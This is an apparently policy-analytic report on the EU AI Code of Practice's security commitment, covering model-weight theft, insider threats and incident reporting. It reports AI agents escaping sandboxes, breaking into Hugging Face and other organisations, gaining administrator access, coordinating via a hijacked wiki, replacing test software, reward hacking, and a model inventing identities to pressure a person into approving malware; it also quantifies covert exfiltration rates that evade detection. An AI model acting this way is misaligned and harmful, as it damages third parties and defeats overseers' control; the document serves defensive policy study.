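A limit also has to be outside the attacker's control. An intruder who takes over the inference server can switch off any limit set there, so separate network equipment should enforce it. The limit should cover every outbound connection, including those for maintenance and backups. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server send a message only in response to an incoming request. According to the same paper, the technology is fairly mature and Anthropic already uses such limits.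 Limits are harder to apply in practice because developers have legitimate reasons to move whole models between data centres, and these transfers need an exception that a thief will try to exploit.

Companies can also check whether answers contain hidden data. A trusted machine can run the model again on the same request and compare its output with the server's answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a statistical method that updates its result after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The method quickly detected the cruder attacks on all four models tested. Some subtler attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, the thief with 1,000 servers would need about nine months instead of 27 days, and the company would have far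 more than 250 answers to examine in that time.

Output limits protect small secrets less well than they protect weights, as *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* acknowledges. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, perhaps a dozen long answers. A thief who already had the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. Output limits therefore don't remove the need to keep keys in separate hardware that the inference software cannot read.

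Limits also do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and they do not protect training methods, which RAND notes can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes much stricter protection, in facilities designed to resist the strongest state attackers. These would strictly partition systems from one another and use data links that physically work in only one direction. RAND considers the facilities feasible with proven technology, but their limited connectivity and fixed software would make them impractical for most commercial services. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

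### Copying weights and imitating a model

A competitor can also gain much of a model's ability without access to its weights, through a form of distillation. It sends the model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and is usually weaker than the original, particularly on tasks that the collected answers do not cover. The competitor also needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it. A thief who has the original weights gets the complete model and can run it immediately.

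The defences against theft of weights are of little use against imitation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each amount to about 4 gigabytes of text, less than 1 percent of the size of the compressed weights in the example. Even at 1 megabit per second, an imitator could receive them all in nine hours. Encryption and confidential computing do not help, because the model answers the imitator's queries just as it answers those of paying customers.

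Appendix 4 addresses copying, but its objectives refer to "model parameters", which someone who trains an imitation on the public API's outputs never obtains. The measures in Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 protect internal networks and weights, and none is designed to detect a customer who is collecting training data. One could still argue that an imitator who opens accounts under false names gains "unauthorised access", which Commitment 6 mentions.

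Imitation can still matter under other parts of the Code. An imitation may have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its filters, and a signatory that foresees this should include it in its risk assessment. Defences such as vetting users and monitoring requests would mostly fall under the safety mitigations in Measure 5.1. Developers have to deal with the commercial harm from imitation through their terms of service and ordinary law.

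## Protecting weights from insiders, including AI models

Encryption and locked doors do little to stop someone who already has permission to work with the weights. An engineer who repairs the training cluster can often copy files from it, and an AI agent running on the company's servers is already inside the network. Every Security Goal must cover such insiders. Appendix 4.4 lists four measures against them: background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, and checks of training data for tampering.

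### Who counts as an insider

Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and also include "accidental model leakage". Their examples are senior management, a senior researcher, other disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that exfiltrates itself.

These insiders have little in common apart from their access. A spy applies for the job in order to steal, while a disgruntled researcher may have worked honestly for years. Someone who uploads a file to the wrong place by mistake has no motive, so a background check would not help. Senior managers are probably the hardest to guard against, because they can order exceptions to the rules and appoint the people who enforce them. The background checks in Appendix 4.4 apply to "employees and contractors",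 so they may not cover a founder or board member.

The word "hostile" is hard to apply when the insider is a model. A model that breaks out of a test to look for the answers bears its developer no ill will, so on a narrow reading it would not be an insider threat. The word makes more sense as a description of the operation than of the motive. The definition supports this reading, since it lists self-exfiltration without mentioning the model's motive.

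The definition of an insider threat also covers models without systemic risk, because the glossary includes them under "AI model". A small coding assistant from another company can therefore be an insider threat. The sandbox measure, however, refers only to "models", which in the Code means systemic-risk models. A signatory that followed the wording exactly could sandbox its strongest model and run the coding assistant on the same network without a sandbox.

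The definition of self-exfiltration is similarly broad. It covers a model gaining access to its weights, even if it doesn't move them off-site. It also covers one model taking another's weights, because the model taking them is "an unauthorised actor".

### Background checks and European law

Signatories must vet employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, who might reasonably obtain that access, or who could get into the systems that control it. Appendix 3.5 also makes outside evaluators' access to a model subject to this requirement.

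A background check can expose an invented employer, a false identity or a conviction for data theft. It is much less useful against a well-prepared spy with a clean record, or an employee who takes a bribe from a gang three years after being hired. The objective mentions only insiders "attempting to gain work-related access", and the Code does not require a company to repeat the check.

European law limits how employers may check criminal records. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a private company may process data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The Code is voluntary and presumably does not count as such a law. Article 55 of the AI Act is legally binding, but it requires "adequate" cybersecurity without mentioning criminal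 records, so relying on it alone would be risky for a company. National rules differ. In Germany, for example, an employer may generally ask only about convictions relevant to the job.

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data on political opinions, religion, health and trade union membership, some of which a government vetting officer might want to know. Asking applicants for consent rarely solves this, because those who need the job are not really free to refuse. The company must also collect no more data than it needs, so a detailed check may be proportionate for an administrator who can copy the weights but excessive for a researcher who can only query the model. Under EU free movement rules, an employer also cannot reject citizens of other member states because of their nationality.

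A company with offices in San Francisco and Paris may therefore be able to check its American staff more thoroughly, although both groups can log in to the same systems. A spy could avoid the stricter checks by applying to the Paris office. Where the law forbids a check, the signatory could use another measure, such as keeping new employees away from the weights for their first year or giving them only interfaces that do not allow copying.

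### Staff training and approval by two people

The second measure is training staff to recognise and report insider threats. Colleagues may notice things that software misses, such as a researcher who asks for files unrelated to her project. But the objective is only "awareness of the risk", which a company can achieve with an annual course even if nobody reports anything. Employees may hesitate to report a friend, and especially a boss. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, may help a little, because one of its examples of a healthy culture is that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.

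None of this stops a determined employee who has passed the check, keeps quiet and has the necessary permissions. Appendix 4.3 limits how many people can get around the hardened interfaces, but each of them can still act alone. Appendix 4.5 requires periodic integrity tests of staff, which may catch some such employees.

The most obvious missing measure is two-person approval. RAND recommends it at SL3 for changes to sensitive code, and a company could extend it to bulk copying of weights and to new administrator accounts. A thief would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The rule slows urgent repairs, and approvals can become a formality when engineers handle dozens a day. It also offers limited protection against a senior manager who can pressure both people. Still, a signatory that takes the insider part of its Security Goal seriously will probably need a similar rule.

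### Why a model can be an insider

A chatbot that only returns text has few ways to steal model weights, but an agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use other services. Developers use agents to write code and run experiments, which requires giving them credentials. The company's access controls treat an agent with valid credentials much like an employee who has logged in.

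An agent's weights normally sit on inference servers, while its commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other machines. To exfiltrate itself, a model would have to leave the sandbox, gain access to the weights, and move terabytes of data out unnoticed. It would then need enough chips to run the copy. The sandbox measure addresses the first step, and the measures in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 address the next two.

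*AI Insider Risk* (2025) warns that AI insiders could be faster, cheaper and more effective than human ones, and that few organisations are thinking seriously about them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that conventional cybersecurity cannot solve the problem, and proposes that AI experts work with specialists in protecting organisations from their own staff. Some of those specialists' methods, such as testing someone before granting access and keeping permissions narrow, should carry over well to AI models, but methods that rely on the threat of dismissal or prison will not. Appendix 4.4 requires vetting for people but no equivalent test for models before they receive credentials.

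The early evidence came from research settings. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* lists preliminary forms of blackmail, sabotage, leaks and self-exfiltration among the behaviours models have shown there. In 2026, developers reported cases outside research settings.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. Agents escaped the sandbox and searched for solutions elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI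 never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dates below come from the same account and from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software service. Staff trace an alert to the test but let it continue |
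| 4–7 July | The service fails. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and discloses this |

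At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. At OpenAI, they controlled the research cluster and also obtained access tokens for cloud systems that manage secrets and identities. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw this as the first real-world case of lost control, though the immediate consequences were limited.

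OpenAI listed credentials, code and test data among what the agents took, but not model weights. It said the cluster supported virtual machines for research, which suggests that the weights were stored elsewhere. Even so, the agents came closer to the weights than a sandbox should allow, since a system that manages secrets may hold credentials for many other systems.

The size of the weights would have made them harder to steal. The compressed weights of the hypothetical model in the previous section are about 700 times larger than one private file that the agents downloaded, which was 731 megabytes. The agents had eleven days between regaining internet access and the alert on 19 July. That would have been more than enough time to copy the weights out at 100 megabits per second, but far too little at 1 megabit per second, so a strict output limit could have prevented the theft if the agents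 had reached them.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the event that matters most for weight security, the access to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

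By 23 July, OpenAI had also shut down the work it knew of involving the prototype's family of models and locked down the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. The late discovery shows the value of the registry of copies in Appendix 4.2.

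### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Anthropic's models also attacked real organisations during tests. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses the two companies' cases together. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during tests that it had misconfigured, dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported these as break-ins at other organisations, not as a theft of its own weights.

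In October Anthropic published a review of another incident involving Mythos 5, this time in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts that the model invented identities to pressure a person into approving malware. Turning the model away from the attack proved "very difficult", even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic replied that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

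This case also shows a weakness in two-person approval. The second person offers little protection if a model can impersonate the first, so a company would have to confirm who is asking through a channel the model cannot use.

### Whether sandboxes are enough

Appendix 4.4 gives virtual machines and code execution isolation as examples of sandboxes. OpenAI had a sandbox and had tested it. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the test environment "highly isolated". The company could plausibly have told the AI Office that it had implemented this measure.

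The agents got out through a software installation service that OpenAI had deliberately made available to them, and which had unknown flaws. A sandbox is only as secure as the services a model can reach from inside it, and the Code does not mention those services. At Anthropic, the problem was misconfigured tests. A signatory therefore has to check the setup of each test as well as the strength of the sandbox.

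In October, a stricter sandbox stopped Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from uploading a file to a server in Beijing during a test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no outside connection, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). This is a single case involving one small test file, and some critics argued that Cohere's method may have steered the model towards the behaviour. Cutting every connection also makes agents less useful, because many tasks require them to install software or read web pages.

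OpenAI's main defence is that it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These are the company's own results, and it improved its monitoring with hindsight.

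The defence explains the incident, but other signatories still face the problem. Appendix 3.4 requires them to give evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, so they will keep running tests of this kind. The sandbox has to contain the model even without those mitigations. The same appendix requires appropriate security for evaluations but does not specify what that means.

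There were human failures as well as software failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they did not treat this as an insider threat and advised that the test did not need to stop. Training about disgruntled colleagues would not have prepared them for this, so the training that Appendix 4.4 requires should also cover models.

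OpenAI has since announced changes that go well beyond Appendix 4.4:

- High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can reach from the sandbox.
- It is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly.
- It monitors the reasoning of its frontier models during training and tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

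The second layer of isolation is probably the most important of these changes, because it is designed on the assumption that the first will fail. Monitoring depends on models reasoning in human-readable text, which they may not always do.

OpenAI also has a system in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run that OpenAI examined. The system resembles requiring two people to approve an action, and the reviewing model has to be as independent as the second person would be. During the incident, one agent stopped because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent on the message board told it to.

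### Sabotage and training data

The fourth measure protects the model from sabotage. Someone with access to the training data could add examples that teach a model to behave badly whenever it sees a certain phrase. Such a model could later help a thief from inside the network, so the measure is also somewhat relevant to theft. Checks can find crude tampering, such as a sudden batch of near-identical documents. They are less likely to find a few harmless-looking examples among billions, especially if the saboteur knows how the checks work.

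The objective covers sabotage of "model training and use", but the listed measure covers only training data. An employee or an AI agent could also change the training code or the programs that grade a model's answers. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced trusted test software in an internal store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement, but checking the training data would not have revealed the swap.

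A model can also learn to misbehave without any tampering. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and getting around the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Checks for tampering would have found nothing, because the problem was in what the graders rewarded. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is impossible.

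## How the defences are tested, reported and checked

Signatories can install every defence in Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 and still not know whether they would stop a thief. Appendix 4.5 requires them to "obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal". It lists seven measures: outside reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties, integrity tests for staff, a channel for reports from outsiders, software that detects intruders, and a team that responds to them.

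### Simulated attacks and other tests

Red-teaming has to be "frequent" and cover both networks and physical access, so testers should try to phish an engineer and to walk into a data centre.

Every Security Goal must cover a ten-person gang, which would put in 40 person-months of work over four months. Four testers hired for two weeks put in about two, so their failure to reach the weights would be weak evidence that the gang would fail too. The company can make up some of the difference by giving its testers source code or an employee's login at the start. It can also have them steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, which would test the alerts and output limits without endangering the model. The Code does not specify the size of the exercise, the testers' starting access or the use of a dummy file, and it apparently allows the red team to consist of the company's own staff.

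The Code calls for a "competitive" bug bounty programme, presumably one that pays enough to attract good outside researchers, but it only has to cover "public-facing endpoints", such as the login page and the API. The servers that store the weights should be deep inside the network, where bounty hunters are not allowed, so a programme that finds few bugs is little evidence that those servers are safe.

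The Code does not define "periodic personnel integrity testing", but a company might, for example, send employees a fake bribe offer and see who reports it. Such tests can damage trust, and national labour law may restrict covert ones. Integrity testing is the only measure the Code lists for validating defences against insiders, and it applies only to people. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, so a signatory that wants to validate all its insider defences also has to test whether its AI agents can escape from their sandboxes.

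Outsiders sometimes find problems without looking for a reward. In 2026 four cybersecurity experts documented how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had turned DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, into a message board. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Appendix 4.5 requires companies to give third parties a secure channel for reporting security issues, but sets no deadline for a reply.

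### Catching an intruder

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour, and an intrusion detection system (IDS) looks for signs of a break-in, often in network traffic. Signatories must install one or both "on all networks and devices". A security team must monitor the EDR alerts and deal with breaches "in a timely and effective manner".

The Code sets no deadline for the response and does not require anyone to be on duty at night. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 28 minutes to copy over a fast connection, so a timely response to that theft would have to come within minutes. Staff also need the authority to stop what they find. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the company's own agents and let the test continue.

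A signatory may install only an IDS, but the team's listed duty is to watch for EDR alerts. A signatory could hardly use this small flaw in the wording to justify ignoring its IDS, because the objective is to respond to malicious activity however the company detects it.

### When an outsider has to review the defences

Appendix 4.5 calls for "independent external validation of security mitigation effectiveness if internal expertise is inadequate". This is the only conditional objective among the 25 in Appendix 4. A signatory with adequate expertise needs neither an outside review nor a substitute for one, because the objective does not apply to it. The signatory itself first judges whether its expertise is adequate.

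There is a reasonable case for the condition. Google's security staff probably know more about attacks on large data centres than most auditors do. A reviewer also has to learn in detail how the defences work, and each additional person who knows this could leak it. Outside help is probably most useful to small companies with few specialists, which the condition targets.

But outside review also provides independence, which expertise cannot replace. A team that checks its own design may repeat the assumptions that caused a flaw, and its managers may not welcome a finding that delays a release. A company with weak expertise will also find it hard to recognise that weakness.

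The Code is stricter about tests of the model itself. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to an accepted reference model or the signatory has searched early and found nobody qualified. A signatory that used none must justify this in its Model Report, whereas one that skipped an outside security review doesn't have to explain why. For the most capable models, the condition is hard to defend, since the damage from a mistaken self-assessment would fall mostly on people outside the company.

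Measure 8.1 requires signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for giving the board or a similar body assurance about risk management. That person can be separate from the team that runs the defences, but still works for the company. When a signatory commissions an outside review, the glossary requires that the reviewer have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A consultancy that earned most of its income from that signatory would presumably not qualify.

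### What the AI Office receives

Signatories report on security to the AI Office mainly through the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3(3), the report covers the Security Goal, all the defences, how they compare with guidance such as RAND's, and the reasons for any substitutes. Signatories also outline any new defences planned for versions they expect to develop over the next six months.

Under Measure 7.4, a company that has commissioned outside security reviews also attaches "any available reports" from them, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The reviewer keeps control over publication.

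The Office can ask for more information. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show these on request. It also requires them to have a detailed description of their safety mitigations ready, but not of their security mitigations. The results of a red-team exercise may therefore stay in the company's files until the Office requests them.

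The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, which may be months after the weights became worth stealing. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but must send an interim report without delay. The interim report only has to cover why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, so it can leave out the Security Goal and the list of defences. A model could be on the market for three weeks before the Office sees how the signatory protects its weights.

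A company does not need to submit a Model Report for a model it never places on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so that model may not have needed one. For such a model, the Office would have to rely on the Framework, which describes security only at a high level, and on the company's answers to its questions.

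Signatories must give the Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security laws require redactions. The Code does not limit this exception to the laws of EU countries, so a US company could apparently remove details that US law classifies. This should rarely affect defences against criminals. It is more likely to matter when a company works with an intelligence agency to defend against foreign states, and the Office may then have few other sources. An agency's informal preference for secrecy would not justify a redaction, because the law must require it.

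A Model Report that describes every defence is worth stealing. Companies submit their reports through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the information.

### What the public can learn

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

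| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Security Goal | In the Model Report | Not explicitly required |
| Defences | All of them | A high-level description |
| Substitutes for listed measures | Each one, with a justification | Not explicitly required |
| Outside security reviews | Any available reports, subject to confidentiality | Only if someone chooses to publish them |
| Red-team results | On request, if not already in the Model Report | Not explicitly required |

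Outsiders can learn from a good summary that a company encrypts its weights and limits access to them, but usually not how many people can copy the files, how long updates take, or whether the last red team reached the weights. They also have no way to check whether the summary is accurate.

Much of this secrecy is sensible, because a list of unfixed flaws would help a thief. Secrecy about the Security Goal is harder to justify. A company that admitted it had not planned for state attackers might attract some, but capable states can probably find this out for themselves. If companies published the goal, customers, researchers and legislators would learn which attackers each company is trying to stop and could compare it with its competitors.

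### The five-day report

A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as an exfiltration of weights, after learning that its model was involved. The Code sets some other deadlines in "business days" but not this one, so weekends presumably count. The signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds a root cause analysis.

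These rules work well when a model breaks into another company, but badly when someone simply steals the model's weights. Suppose a gang phishes an engineer and copies the weights. Measure 9.3 applies if the model's "involvement" directly or indirectly led to the breach, but here the model was only the thing stolen. On a literal reading, the five-day deadline would never start to run, because the company would never learn of any involvement. The final report would also have to describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, even though there were none.

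The measure mentions "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets suggest that Samwald and colleagues also had theft by others in mind. Their glossary includes transfers of weights by "an unauthorised actor". But this doesn't settle whether the measure covers ordinary theft. An outsider could trick a company's coding agent into sending out the weights, and the glossary's wording could apply to thefts like this, which involve the model, even if the measure excludes ordinary theft.

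The AI Act does not settle whether the theft of a model is a serious incident. Its definition of the term, in Article 3(49), lists harms such as deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not model theft. The Act's definitions prevail over competing readings of the Code.

The best argument for reading the reporting duty to include ordinary theft is the Code's purpose. Commitment 6 treats theft as a source of systemic risk, and the AI Office cannot warn anyone about a theft it does not know about. A signatory would be wise to report, especially as the recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a signatory that did not report could plausibly defend that choice from the text, which is a serious gap in a chapter meant to prevent theft.

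The Office might still learn of a theft later, through an updated Model Report. Theft of the weights would normally undermine the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, and Measure 7.6 would then require the company to update the report. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so and another five business days after approving the update to share it, by which time the thief could have made many copies.

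### Incident reports in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how much depends on the company's own judgement, although none involved a known theft of weights. EU officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI later filed an incident report about the hijacked German wiki. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

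OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* pointed out that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing extends to incident reporting. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is harder for the Code's signatories to argue that testing is exempt, because Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the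 entire model lifecycle".

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office used formal requests for information as well as incident reports. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Commission Vice-President Virkkunen had said by Wednesday 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new enforcement powers that week. The Office therefore made its first requests between Monday 24 August and that Wednesday, and Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

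The requests covered security and copyright. On security, Virkkunen said the main question was how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how they protect their physical infrastructure, so the questions largely overlapped with Commitment 6. It also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission has not named the recipients or published a full list of questions.

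*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but Euractiv and Mondaq both link that figure to the copyright questions. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the security questions. The Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, so a company that received no request is not necessarily less secure or less cooperative than one that did.

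According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems, but providers of general-purpose models do. Under the law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

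On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, a report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October and stressed that a request does not in itself establish a violation. Neither account mentions a formal finding or a fine. ECO reported that the Office was still questioning the two companies in November.

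On 2 December, Mätzler described the requests as the end of a grace period. In his view, the Office now expects providers to have written their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. This matters especially for Commitment 6 because the Commission had promised signatories some leniency on cybersecurity without saying when it would end.

### Fines and the limits of checking

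The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. A start-up with a turnover of EUR 50 million could be fined up to EUR 15 million, or 30 percent of its annual turnover.

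A breach must be intentional or negligent to incur a fine, and the amount of the fine depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration. Ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly can also lead to a fine of up to the same maximum. The fines are for breaking the AI Act, so the Commission would have to show that a signatory's security was inadequate under Article 55, and a breach of Commitment 6 would serve as evidence. A successful theft would not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, since even adequate defences can fail.

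The Commission can also evaluate a model, order corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU. An evaluation can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the data centre storing it is physically secure. Mondaq describes inspections of company premises only for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models. The AI Office may therefore have to check physical security through documents, outside reviewers and any access a company grants voluntarily.

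The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

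A company's employees may know more about its weak defences than the Office can learn from documents. The Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which an engineer could use to report, for example, that a registry of copies is incomplete or that the company hasn't fixed the weaknesses a red team found.

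## How the security commitment changed from draft to draft

From December 2024 until July 2025, the draft Code required signatories to reach RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The final text instead describes the attackers that signatories must guard against, and it mentions RAND only in its reporting rules.

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, the experts who led the Code's working groups, presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text was due by 2 May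 2025 but came out on 10 July.

| Feature | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named attackers | Insiders only | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | The same, with AI systems among the insiders | Defined non-state attackers, insiders and "other expected" attackers |
| Named security level | None | SL3 benchmark, with SL4 or above encouraged against states | SL3 goal or equivalent, with SL4 compulsory against foreseeable attackers of that strength | None |
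| Protected assets | Unreleased weights, and what is needed to train or use the model | Unreleased weights and assets such as algorithmic insights | The same, plus training data and code | Models and their infrastructure, with specific measures mainly for unreleased weights |
| Named standards | None | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, several from NIST and others | Largely the same | None as a requirement |
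| Numerical indicators | None for security | Two, with targets of 100% | None | None |
| Exemption for less capable models | None | None | None, but riskier models may come first | Models inferior to one the public can download |
| Freedom to substitute measures | Full, as all measures are suggestions | None for listed measures | Full, if the defences meet the SL3 goal | Allowed if the substitute achieves the same objective |

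### One paragraph in November 2024

The first draft covered security in one paragraph. Signatories had to describe in their Framework how they would protect unreleased weights and "related unreleased assets and information necessary to train or use" the models. The defences had to be proportionate to the risk and "could" include hardened interfaces, accredited security reviews and screening for insiders.

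The draft named no outside attacker, so a company could not tell how strong its defences had to be. The drafters knew the paragraph was unfinished, and directly below it they asked participants which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models and how they should differ from those in other fields.

### The SL3 benchmark of December 2024

The second draft was far more specific than the first. Its Commitment 12 covered only security, while the first draft had combined security and safety mitigations in one measure. Signatories had to protect their weights and "associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights" against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats". Their defences had to be in line with the SL3 benchmark. The drafters also encouraged signatories to work towards SL4 or above if they expected theft attempts by states.

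The drafters specified SL3, the level they believed appropriate, because participants had asked for more concrete mitigations. They wrote that they anticipated feedback on the level, but did not explain why they preferred it to a lower or higher one.

RAND uses "benchmark" to mean the full list of measures at a security level. If Commitment 12 used the word in that sense, it included every SL3 measure, even the supplier requirements that Appendix 4 now lacks.

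The draft also contained its own lists of measures. Signatories had to adopt every measure, because each list set out what their security "will include, but is not limited to". The measures included frequent reviews by an accredited third party and keeping weights off machines that hosted anything less sensitive.

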